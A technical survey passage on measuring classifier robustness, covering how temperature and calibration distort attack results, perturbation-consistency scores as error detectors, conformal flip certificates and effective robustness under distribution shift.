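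Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, traced the problem to rounding and to underflow, in which tiny numbers become zero. Before computing the loss, they divide the logits by the gap between the two highest, which cancels any earlier rescaling, and multiply them by a chosen constant t. For two classes, their formula gives the strongest gradient when t is about 1.28, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.78. They reported stronger attacks with this method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than with cross-entropy or the usual losses based on logit differences.

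### A text classifier that only looked robust

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured how large the error can be. They trained the language model DeBERTa to classify Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative, then changed only the temperature. This raised the model's average confidence on clean reviews from 97.08% to 99.98% in one version and lowered it to 50.00007% in another.

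The attacks edit words or characters until the label changes. TextFooler, for example, tests replacement words and keeps those that reduce the probability of the correct answer. If that probability barely moves whatever the edit, the attack has no signal for separating useful edits from useless ones. In the underconfident version, the average confidence exceeds one half by only about a dozen of the smallest steps that a 32-bit number can represent near that value.

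To recalibrate a model, Raina and colleagues chose the temperature that maximized the likelihood of the correct labels on a separate set of clean reviews. They ran the attack on the recalibrated copy, then tested the original model on the texts the attack found. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Clean | TextFooler | TextFooler after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96 | 17.82 | not needed |
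| Confidence raised | 88.96 | 54.35 | 17.82 |
| Confidence lowered | 88.96 | 20.98 | 21.89 |
| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 88.56 | 47.22 | 18.79 |
| PGD-based training, normalised gradients | 88.59 | 58.02 | 17.73 |
| Danskin-based adversarial training | 87.90 | 56.54 | 18.36 |

Raising the confidence tripled the measured accuracy, and recalibration removed the entire gain. With two other attacks, the pattern was similar. Accuracy under PWWS rose from 20.42% to 59.29% and fell to 20.45% after recalibration, while accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.11% to 65.60% and fell to 21.64%. Accuracy changed least under BAE, the weakest attack, rising from 31.39% to 37.71% and returning to 31.39%. The gain was false because the confident version gives every text the same label as the ordinary model, so both misclassify the same texts.

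Recalibration failed for the underconfident version, probably because the search for the best temperature stopped too early. In principle, the best temperature should give all three versions the same logits, because both altered versions differ from the original by a constant factor. When Raina and colleagues instead searched for the temperature at which an attack did the most damage, accuracy under TextFooler fell to 17.82% for this version too. This search takes much longer because it repeats the attack at each temperature, while ordinary recalibration needs only predictions on clean texts.

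The last row matters most in practice because it shows that a training method can cause the same problem by accident. The Danskin method, a form of adversarial training designed to find a better update direction, divides each training gradient by its length. Raina and colleagues found that this step caused the overconfidence. Models trained with it had an average confidence of 99.97%, compared with 96.98% without it. To confirm this, they added the step to ordinary and PGD-based training, and those models became overconfident too. PGD-based training without normalised gradients reached only 19.92% under TextFooler, so a researcher comparing the two versions could have mistaken a side effect of normalisation for a 38-point gain in robustness.

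Training at a high temperature is a separate matter because it changes what the network learns. Raina and colleagues trained with a temperature of 200 and still measured a gain after recalibration. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.79% to 26.83%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.56% to 87.55%. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports very high robustness to gradient-based attacks when the same idea is applied to image networks. That claim also needs to be checked after recalibration, because training at a high temperature pushes the logits far apart, which makes the network extremely confident when used at temperature 1.

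### Confidence after adversarial training

Training methods also differ in how confident their networks are, which complicates comparisons between them. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. It defined overconfidence as the average confidence of wrong predictions, and found that the robust networks were consistently less overconfident, even on clean pictures.

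Being less overconfident doesn't make the robust networks better calibrated. Raising the temperature makes any network less overconfident by this definition, but also less confident when it is right. Grabinski and colleagues acknowledge that the robust networks were not always better calibrated, especially on clean data, but they report an average calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.19 for the robust networks and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. An error of 0.67 is hard to believe for networks that are both accurate and highly confident, so the finding on overconfidence is safer to use. It agrees with *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which found a smaller gap between the two highest logits in robust networks.

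Newer evidence doesn't support a general link between robustness and calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 pairs of ImageNet networks with and without adversarial training. The combined calibration error rose slightly with adversarial training, from 0.0056 to 0.0068, though the statistical evidence for a difference was weak. Across all 326 networks in the study, robustness and calibration were not significantly correlated. In three pairs of ResNet-type networks similar to those in the 2022 study, however, adversarial training reduced the calibration error from 0.2722 to 0.0876. The earlier result therefore seems to depend on the choice of networks.

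Calibration can also fail under attack. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss without explicitly enforcing calibration on perturbed inputs. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an adversarially trained model held up under standard attacks but did worse under an attack on the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. The study suggests that poor calibration made the model vulnerable. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that attacks usually increased the calibration error of the confidence that GPT-4 stated in words. One way of asking for confidence gave better calibrated answers, but attacks changed those answers more.

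A difference in confidence alone can make one training method look more stable than another. Suppose two networks classify inputs into two classes, and their logits differ only by a constant positive factor. Before an attack, one has a confidence of 0.99 and the other 0.65, roughly typical of ordinary and robust networks respectively. They always predict the same label, and an attack removes the same fraction of the logit margin from both.

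| Margin removed | Shift from 0.99 | Shift from 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| 50% | 0.081 | 0.073 |
| 90% | 0.377 | 0.135 |
| 120% (label changes) | 0.705 | 0.181 |

At a tolerance of 0.02, the confident network looks more stable when the attack removes 20% of the margin. At 0.15, the less confident one looks more stable when the attack removes 90%, and at 0.2 it counts as stable even after its label has changed. Real networks differ in more than scale, so a gap between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one may well reflect some real difference in stability, but the robust ratio alone can't show how much.

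### The constant classifier

A classifier that gives the same probabilities for every input is perfectly stable but useless. Its robust ratio is 1 at every tolerance, its KL divergence and slope are 0, and no perturbation flips its label. At an extremely high temperature, a network's probabilities are nearly the same for every input, although its labels still vary. A barely trained final layer may also look stable. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) predicted before testing that such a layer would score within or near the normal range on their consistency measure.

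Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, require that a constant classifier get a perfect robustness score, whereas some researchers take that score as proof that a stability measure must include correctness. They want robustness and accuracy to be separate properties because researchers can't settle whether the two conflict if the definition of one includes the other. They also require that robustness depend only on the classifier and the task, not on the tool that measures it. By that standard, the 54.35% in the film-review experiment was only a poor estimate of the classifier's robustness.

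Tibo and colleagues then connect the two properties again. A correct prediction can become wrong only if the perturbation changes either the predicted label or the true one, so

accuracy on perturbed inputs ≥ clean accuracy − share of true labels changed − share of predicted labels changed

If a network has a clean accuracy of 90%, and random noise changes 2% of its predicted labels and 1% of the true ones, its accuracy under noise is at least 87%. For a constant classifier on CIFAR-10, with perturbations that don't change the true labels, the same subtraction gives 10%, which is its exact accuracy. This is a good argument for measuring accuracy and stability separately, since the two together give a useful guarantee. But the guarantee requires stable labels, and stable probabilities are no substitute, because at scale 0.1 a shift of only 0.075 was enough to change the label.

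A measure that includes correctness doesn't always expose a constant classifier either. If 95% of the X-rays in a test set show healthy patients, a program that always answers "healthy" has a robust accuracy of 95%. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would reveal the problem, because the program misses every ill patient.

### What each remedy loses

Evaluators can recalibrate every network on clean data before they compare probabilities. If the temperature search works, this removes the whole difference between networks that differ only in scale. It only partly solves the problem for other networks. A calibrated network's average confidence equals its accuracy, so an ordinary network with 95% accuracy still starts with higher confidence than a robust one with 84%. With two classes, the confidence of a typical prediction can then fall by 0.45 in the first network before the label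 changes, but by only 0.34 in the second. A single temperature fitted to clean images also doesn't guarantee calibration under attack.

Scale-free margins avoid the need for a temperature. Croce and Hein built the loss in one of AutoAttack's attacks from such a margin, the difference of logits ratio. Without its minus sign, it is

ratio = (logit of the true class − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

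For a picture of a cat, the ratio is 0.5 whether the logits are 2, 1 and 0 or 200, 100 and 0. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the ratio either, though it does change the normalised outputs that Yu, Qin and colleagues used for their KL score. But the ratio depends on the third class. If frog's logit rises from 0 to 0.9, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.91, even though cat's lead over dog stays the same. With two classes there is no third logit, so the ratio can't be used for deepfake detectors. It was also designed to guide an attack, and a change of 0.1 in it has no obvious meaning for a user.

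The distance to the nearest adversarial example is another scale-free margin. It works with two classes and has a clear meaning, but it doesn't measure how the probabilities shift before the label changes, which the robust ratio was meant to measure.

Reporting accuracy next to a stability score exposes the constant classifier, at least when the classes are balanced. It can't expose a change of temperature, since all three versions of model B have the same accuracy. To detect that change, readers also need the average clean confidence or the calibration error. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) plots robust accuracy against calibration error, both under AutoAttack at ε = 2/255, so poor calibration is visible even when accuracy is high. However, two numbers often don't give a single ranking of the models.

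All the corrections that remove scale can also hide differences that matter in practice, because people use the probabilities a system actually produces. The hospital in the earlier example refers a case to a doctor when confidence is below 0.8. Suppose an attack lowers the logit difference from 2 to 1. At scale 1, confidence falls from 0.881 to 0.731 and a doctor sees the case. At scale 5, confidence stays above 0.99 and no doctor sees it. At scale 0.1, confidence is below 0.8 from the start, so the hospital refers every such case, attacked or not. The three systems assign the same labels but refer different cases, and recalibrating them before the test would hide this. A hospital that wants to know how an attack would affect its patients should therefore test the probabilities as deployed, while a researcher comparing the stability of networks produced by different training methods should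 recalibrate first.

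## When stability scores add to accuracy and confidence

People use stability scores to find one model's wrong predictions, for example so that a doctor can check them, and to measure how differently two models react when their inputs change. A score can fail at the first task and still be useful for the second. In October 2026, Kalita and Singh published a large test of the first task. They asked whether a prediction's stability under small, harmless changes helps to tell if it is correct, once the network's ordinary confidence is known.

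### Scores from six mild changes

For each picture, they ran the network on the original and on six altered versions. The changes were a rotation of 2 degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint Gaussian noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. From the outputs they calculated three scores:

- label stability = share of the six versions that keep the original label
- confidence deviation = average absolute change in the highest output probability
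- consistency score = ½ × label stability + ½ × (1 − confidence deviation)

Suppose a network labels a picture "cat" with a confidence of 0.90. It also labels five of six versions of the picture "cat", with confidences of 0.88, 0.90, 0.92, 0.85 and 0.81, but it labels the JPEG version "dog" with a confidence of 0.66. Label stability is 5/6, or 0.83. The confidence changes add up to 0.42, so the deviation is 0.07 and the consistency score is 0.88.

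Confidence deviation compares the highest probabilities even if they belong to different classes. If a prediction switches from one class to another while confidence stays the same, only label stability records the change.

### What a flip requires

Kalita and Singh proved that altering a picture can flip the prediction only if the picture's margin is small compared with how far its logits move. Let z be the logits of the original picture, z + Δ the logits of the altered one, and norm(Δ) the Euclidean norm of the displacement Δ. Let c be the predicted class and γ its margin in logits.

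1. If the label flips, some other class j has caught up with c, so z_j + Δ_j ≥ z_c + Δ_c.
2. Moving terms across gives Δ_j − Δ_c ≥ z_c − z_j. Class j was behind by at least the margin, so Δ_j − Δ_c ≥ γ.
3. The left side is at most |Δ_j| + |Δ_c|. For any two numbers, |a| + |b| ≤ √2 × √(a² + b²).
4. √(Δ_j² + Δ_c²) can't exceed norm(Δ), which includes the same two terms and those of all other classes.

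A flip therefore requires

γ ≤ √2 × norm(Δ)

For the cat with logits 2, 1 and 0, the margin is 1, so the displacement must have a length of at least 0.71 to change the label. At that length, cat and dog tie at 1.5 if cat falls by 0.5 and dog rises by 0.5. A longer displacement need not change the label, which is still "cat" if only frog's logit changes, falling by 10.

The inequality holds for every classifier and every kind of change. For a network with a known Lipschitz constant, it becomes the Euclidean version of the radius rule from Brau and colleagues.

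### When stability can't reveal an error

Running the network on the original picture already gives the margin, so stability scores can add information only through the displacement, and only if the displacement tends to differ between correct and incorrect predictions.

Suppose 100 predictions have identical logits and 80 of them are correct. If the six changes flip 10% of the correct predictions and 10% of the wrong ones, 8 correct and 2 wrong predictions flip. The flipped predictions are then 80% correct, as are the rest, so flips don't help find errors. If the changes instead flip 5% of the correct predictions and 30% of the wrong ones, 4 correct and 6 wrong predictions flip. Flips then help find errors, because 60% of the flipped predictions are wrong, compared with 20% of all 100.

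Kalita and Singh state this as a general condition. If displacement is independent of correctness among pictures with the same original logits, no error detector that adds stability scores can beat the best detector based on those logits alone. Plain confidence may not be that best detector, so the proof doesn't rule out a consistency score beating confidence in practice.

### Results on unaltered test sets

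A good error detector gives correct predictions higher scores than wrong ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

The study comprises 201 evaluations with 1,000 test pictures each. The pictures come from three collections of ordinary photographs (CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Intel-Scene) and from OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans. "Frozen" networks keep their ImageNet weights, and only a new final layer is trained on the task. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting errors.

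| Networks (evaluations) | Confidence | Margin | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional (48) | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers (36) | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Fully trained on CIFAR-10 (42) | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed set of 13 networks (39) | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of final layers (36) | 0.851 | not given | 0.786 | 0.678 |

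The consistency score did worse than confidence in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, the deficit was 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and it appeared in all 16 combinations of network and data set. The score also needs seven runs of the network per picture instead of one, which made it 8 to 15 times slower.

Label stability was close to chance at identifying confident mistakes. Among predictions with a confidence of 0.90 or more, its average AUROC was 0.508, against 0.773 for the margin. Each comparison rested on about 15 errors among 600 pictures, so single evaluations are noisy.

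Label stability is weak partly because it has only seven possible values and many pictures share the highest one. Displacement doesn't have this problem, so it tests the theory better. Kalita and Singh sorted the pictures from each of 84 evaluations into ten groups by margin and checked whether, within each group, correct predictions moved less than wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.515, and it exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 evaluations. This comes close to testing the exact condition in the proof but doesn't quite do so, because pictures with similar margins can still differ in their other logits.

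Replacing confidence deviation with the total variation distance in the formula raised the consistency score's AUROC only slightly for the frozen convolutional networks, from 0.819 to 0.828, still well below 0.876. For the networks fully trained on CIFAR-10, increasing the strength of the changes lowered AUROC from 0.903 at the normal strength to 0.755 at the highest.

Averaging the predictions over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each picture did beat plain confidence for the fully trained networks, with an AUROC of 0.939 compared with 0.920. Kalita and Singh had predicted that no score based on altered pictures would do so. They explain the exception by saying that averaging improves the probability estimates instead of measuring disagreement. That is plausible, but mirrored and shifted copies may also contain information that the six mild changes miss. On the mixed set of 13 networks,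 averaging only matched confidence.

### A guarantee against flips

Kalita and Singh used the flip inequality to certify that a picture will keep its label under the six changes. They combined it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from a sample of similar data. The certificate doesn't depend on finding errors, and it doesn't require true labels or running the six changes on the new picture.

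1. Take n unlabelled pictures of the kind the network will meet. Apply the six changes to each and record R, which is √2 times the largest displacement.
2. Choose a failure rate β and sort the values of R from smallest to largest. The threshold is the value at position (n + 1) × (1 − β), rounded up. For 1,000 pictures and β = 0.05, that is the 951st value.
3. Certify a new picture if its margin is above the threshold.

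If one of the six changes flips a certified picture, then by the inequality the picture's R is at least as large as its margin, and so above the threshold. But a new picture's R is equally likely to land in any of the 1,001 positions among the others, so the chance that it lands above the 951st value is at most 50 in 1,001, just under 5%.

With β = 0.05, the method certified 23.2% of pictures on average. Certified pictures that flipped made up 0.02% of all pictures, and 0.3% in the worst of the 84 evaluations. The network was right on 98.9% of certified pictures and 82.6% of the rest, which is expected because the rule selects large margins.

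The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It limits certified pictures that flip to 5% of all pictures, not 5% of certified ones. For frozen convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the method certified only 1.2% of pictures, so the limit would have held even if every certified picture had flipped. For transformers on STL-10, it certified 63.5%, which makes the guarantee more meaningful. The certificate covers only the six changes, not attacks, and holds only if new pictures resemble the sample.

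### Noise and attacks

The condition in the proof can fail when something has distorted the original output. In two such cases, stability added information. Kalita and Singh tested the 14 fully trained networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Across all corruptions, the consistency score was slightly worse than confidence, at 0.828 against 0.835. On the four kinds of noise, it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11.

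Noise made the networks overconfident, with average confidence exceeding accuracy by 0.38. Blurring was the most informative of the six changes here, with an AUROC of 0.878 on its own, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise.

Kalita and Singh tested whether a detector could learn to use this by training a simple model to combine stability with confidence. AUROC on noise rose by 0.13 when the model was trained on labelled examples of the same corruption, by 0.067 when it was trained on other types of noise, and by 0.002 when it was trained on every kind of corruption except noise. They conclude that stability helps only under a shift that someone has already observed and labelled. That is slightly too strict, because the plain consistency score has no trained weights and still beat the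 margin on noise. Users who know that their pictures are noisy could switch to it without labels, but they can't tell which score to trust if they don't know what has gone wrong with the pictures.

The second exception is telling attacked pictures from clean ones. Kalita and Singh predicted before the experiment that consistency would do this better than confidence. The table gives the AUROC under a ten-step PGD attack that is not designed to evade the detector. Feature movement is how far the network's internal representation shifts under the six changes.

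| Score | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Feature movement | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

Confidence falls below chance because the attack makes the network more confident in wrong answers than it usually is in right ones. An AUROC far below 0.5 is still informative, since the user can reverse the score. A detector that flags unusually high confidence would have an AUROC of 0.630 at 2/255, 0.895 at 4/255 and 0.977 at 8/255. The consistency score's advantage is therefore convincing only at the smallest perturbation size. However, an attack could easily evade the reversed score by stopping at moderate confidence, and that score would be useless for finding ordinary mistakes.

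An attacker who knows about the consistency check can also evade it. On four networks, Kalita and Singh tested attacks designed to change the prediction and keep the new one stable. When stability had the most weight, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.09 at 4/255, but only 6% of attacks still changed the prediction, compared with 98% for the ordinary attack. With a moderate weight on stability at 8/255, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67, and 86% of attacks still succeeded. Kalita and Singh tried only this form of attack and don't claim that the check makes a network robust.

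A different kind of stability score seems to cope better with unfamiliar data. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, measured how much a classifier's learned probability distribution could change before its prediction changed. Their scores kept working with small training sets and shifted data, while the usual measures of uncertainty got worse. One of the scores has the formula

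score = d / (1 + d)

where d is the gap between the two most likely classes, measured in joint probability, the probability of seeing that class together with those features. It therefore doesn't require any perturbed inputs. Unlike ordinary confidence, it is low for rare combinations of features. If the classifier gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1, d is 0.08 when the features occur in 10% of cases and 0.008 when they occur in 1%. This may explain some of the advantage under shift. The experiments used naive Bayes, a simple classifier, on artificial data with four features, so they say little about image networks.

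### Stable but wrong

On the retinal scans, many wrong predictions were very stable. A frozen ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 62.9% and an average consistency score of 0.930. Kalita and Singh call accuracy minus average consistency the consistency–accuracy gap, and here it was −0.301. The gap equals the average instability (0.070) minus the error rate (0.371), so it is negative whenever the error rate exceeds the average instability. It was negative for all 28 frozen combinations of network and data set, but much further below zero on the retinal scans than on the other data sets.

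Features learned from photographs may not suit retinal scans, but this can't fully explain the gap. Retraining the whole ResNet-18 on the scans raised its accuracy to 74.2% and reduced the gap to −0.156. However, a network trained only on retinal scans still had a gap of −0.206. When its accuracy was 62.0% during training, its gap was −0.331, slightly worse than the frozen network's.

Class frequencies explain another part. In the training set, 47.2% of scans are normal and only 8.0% show drusen, small deposits under the retina, while the test set has equal numbers of all four classes. The frozen ResNet-18 classified 12% of the drusen scans correctly, and its wrong predictions on them were as stable as its other predictions. A network biased towards "normal" can keep predicting it however the brightness changes.

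Kalita and Singh corrected for this by adding the following term to each logit:

correction = ln(share of the class in the test set / share of the class in the training set)

For drusen it is ln(0.25/0.080) = 1.14, and for normal scans it is ln(0.25/0.472) = −0.64, so drusen gains almost 1.8 relative to normal. Across all the retinal networks in this part of the study, the correction raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. It also narrowed the average gap from −0.264 to −0.162, closing about 40% of it, and the study does not explain the rest.

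They also produced the same effect on purpose by removing 98% of the bird and cat pictures from CIFAR-10's training set. The network then recognised only 9% of birds and cats in the test set, but the label stability of these pictures was still 0.82. The gap grew from −0.060 to −0.175, and the correction brought it back to −0.083. This is good evidence that rare classes can cause stable errors, which a check for instability will miss.

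### Comparing two models

These negative results matter much less to someone comparing how two models behave. Models A and B from the four-picture example have equal clean confidence, so you can't tell from it how much more B's probabilities shift under attack. Someone comparing the models wants to know how large those shifts are, whether or not they help find errors.

In the experiments on frozen convolutional networks, displacement had almost no correlation with the margin (−0.02), so the margin doesn't predict how far a picture's logits will move. Displacement contains information that the margin lacks, but on unaltered test sets, almost none of that information is about whether the prediction is correct.

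The consistency score is still a risky way to compare models. Kalita and Singh trained one final layer for only 50 steps. It had an accuracy of 79.3% but an average confidence of just 0.255. Its consistency score was 0.945, close to the 0.955 of a fully trained layer. A very high temperature distorts the score in the same way. But a layer with heavy dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random, scored only 0.477.

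The choice of changes also affects the ranking. Kalita and Singh ranked the models by average consistency across all six changes, then across fewer. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, a τ of 0.44 means 72% of model pairs keep their order.

| Number of changes | Average τ with the full ranking | Pairs in the same order |
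|---|---|---|
| One | 0.44 | 72% |
| Three | 0.68 | 84% |
| Five | 0.88 | 94% |

Each change affects the data sets differently. JPEG compression flipped 21.7% of the frozen convolutional networks' predictions on CIFAR-10 but only 2.3% on the retinal scans, where faint noise flipped 21.9%. The 2-degree rotation left the retinal scans, which are only 28 by 28 pixels, unchanged, so one of the six versions of each scan was identical to the original. Without that version, the label stability of the frozen ResNet-18 would be about 0.896 instead of 0.913. A comparison therefore needs a fixed list of changes that matter for the application, with the flip rate for each.

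### Accuracy under shift and effective robustness

Researchers also compare models by their accuracy under a distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differs from its training data. Clean accuracy explains much of the variation between models in this shifted accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks in 213 settings. For networks without special robustness training, clean accuracy explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set, and 83–95% on three others. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) also found strong correlations between clean and shifted accuracy for satellite and wildlife pictures, but weaker ones for some CIFAR-10-C corruptions.

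A new training method can therefore appear to improve robustness merely by improving accuracy in general. Taori and colleagues correct for this with effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy under shift predicted from clean accuracy

The prediction comes from a line fitted to the results of ordinary networks, with each accuracy a converted to ln(a/(1 − a)). In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another from 90% to 76%. If the line predicts 67% for the first and 82% for the second, their effective robustness is +8 and −6 points. The second model is still more accurate on the shifted data, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is how much the special training changes a model's accuracy under shift.

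Effective robustness and relative robustness can have opposite signs, as they did for adversarially trained networks tested on short video sequences. In this test, a network has to label the worst of several similar frames correctly. The adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they lost less accuracy between a typical frame and the worst one than their clean accuracy predicts. But the ResNet-50 networks among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, meaning they labelled fewer of the worst frames correctly than an ordinary ResNet-50 did.

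Kalita and Singh checked whether stability on clean pictures predicts accuracy on new kinds of corruption or effective robustness. Among their 13 mixed networks, clean accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on new kinds of corruption, and consistency added nothing significant. Consistency had a correlation of 0.79 with effective robustness, but this depended on one network with a poorly trained final layer. Without that network, and with the line refitted on the logarithmic scale, the correlation was 0.19.

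Effective robustness also depends on which clean test set defines the line. Image models that learn from captions, such as CLIP, appeared exceptionally robust when researchers measured their clean accuracy on ImageNet, which the models hadn't trained on. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) predicted accuracy under shift from two clean test sets, one for each source of training data. For models trained on LAION, a collection of captioned web pictures, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero. When the captioned pictures are the only clean test set, models trained on ImageNet can look more robust. The correction requires knowing what each model trained on, so it can't be used for models with private training data.

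Vision-language models still look strong without such a correction. Hesse and colleagues report an accuracy under shift of 0.87 for the best one, against 0.79 for the best model trained on a large data set without labels or captions. They suspect that language itself helps, but the raw accuracies don't show whether it does, because the models also learned from different images.

More recently, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per data set and searched the shifted test sets for groups of pictures that break the linear trend between clean and shifted accuracy. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 overall. But it was −0.60 in a subset with 77% of the X-rays, where models that did better on familiar data tended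 to do worse.

This result is hard to dismiss as chance, even though a search for exceptions will usually find some. Different models were used to choose the pictures and to measure the correlation. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the most frequently misclassified pictures showed almost no correlation rather than a negative one. The size of the effect varies, however. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, only a subset of 6–8% had a clearly negative correlation. Vision-language models not trained on the task kept a positive correlation on every data set.

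Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a strong positive trend between clean and shifted accuracy can reveal a weakness in the test. If a shift lowers the accuracy of models that rely on misleading cues, such as a background that happens to go with one class, better clean accuracy should not reliably bring better accuracy under shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the trend even became negative on coloured digits and satellite pictures once the training labels contained enough errors. On the satellite pictures, the trend stayed positive if training stopped before the models had memorised those errors.

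Effective robustness is therefore a useful correction when the models share their training data and the line fits well. Even then, an average over the whole test set can hide that the more accurate model is the worse choice for a large group of patients.
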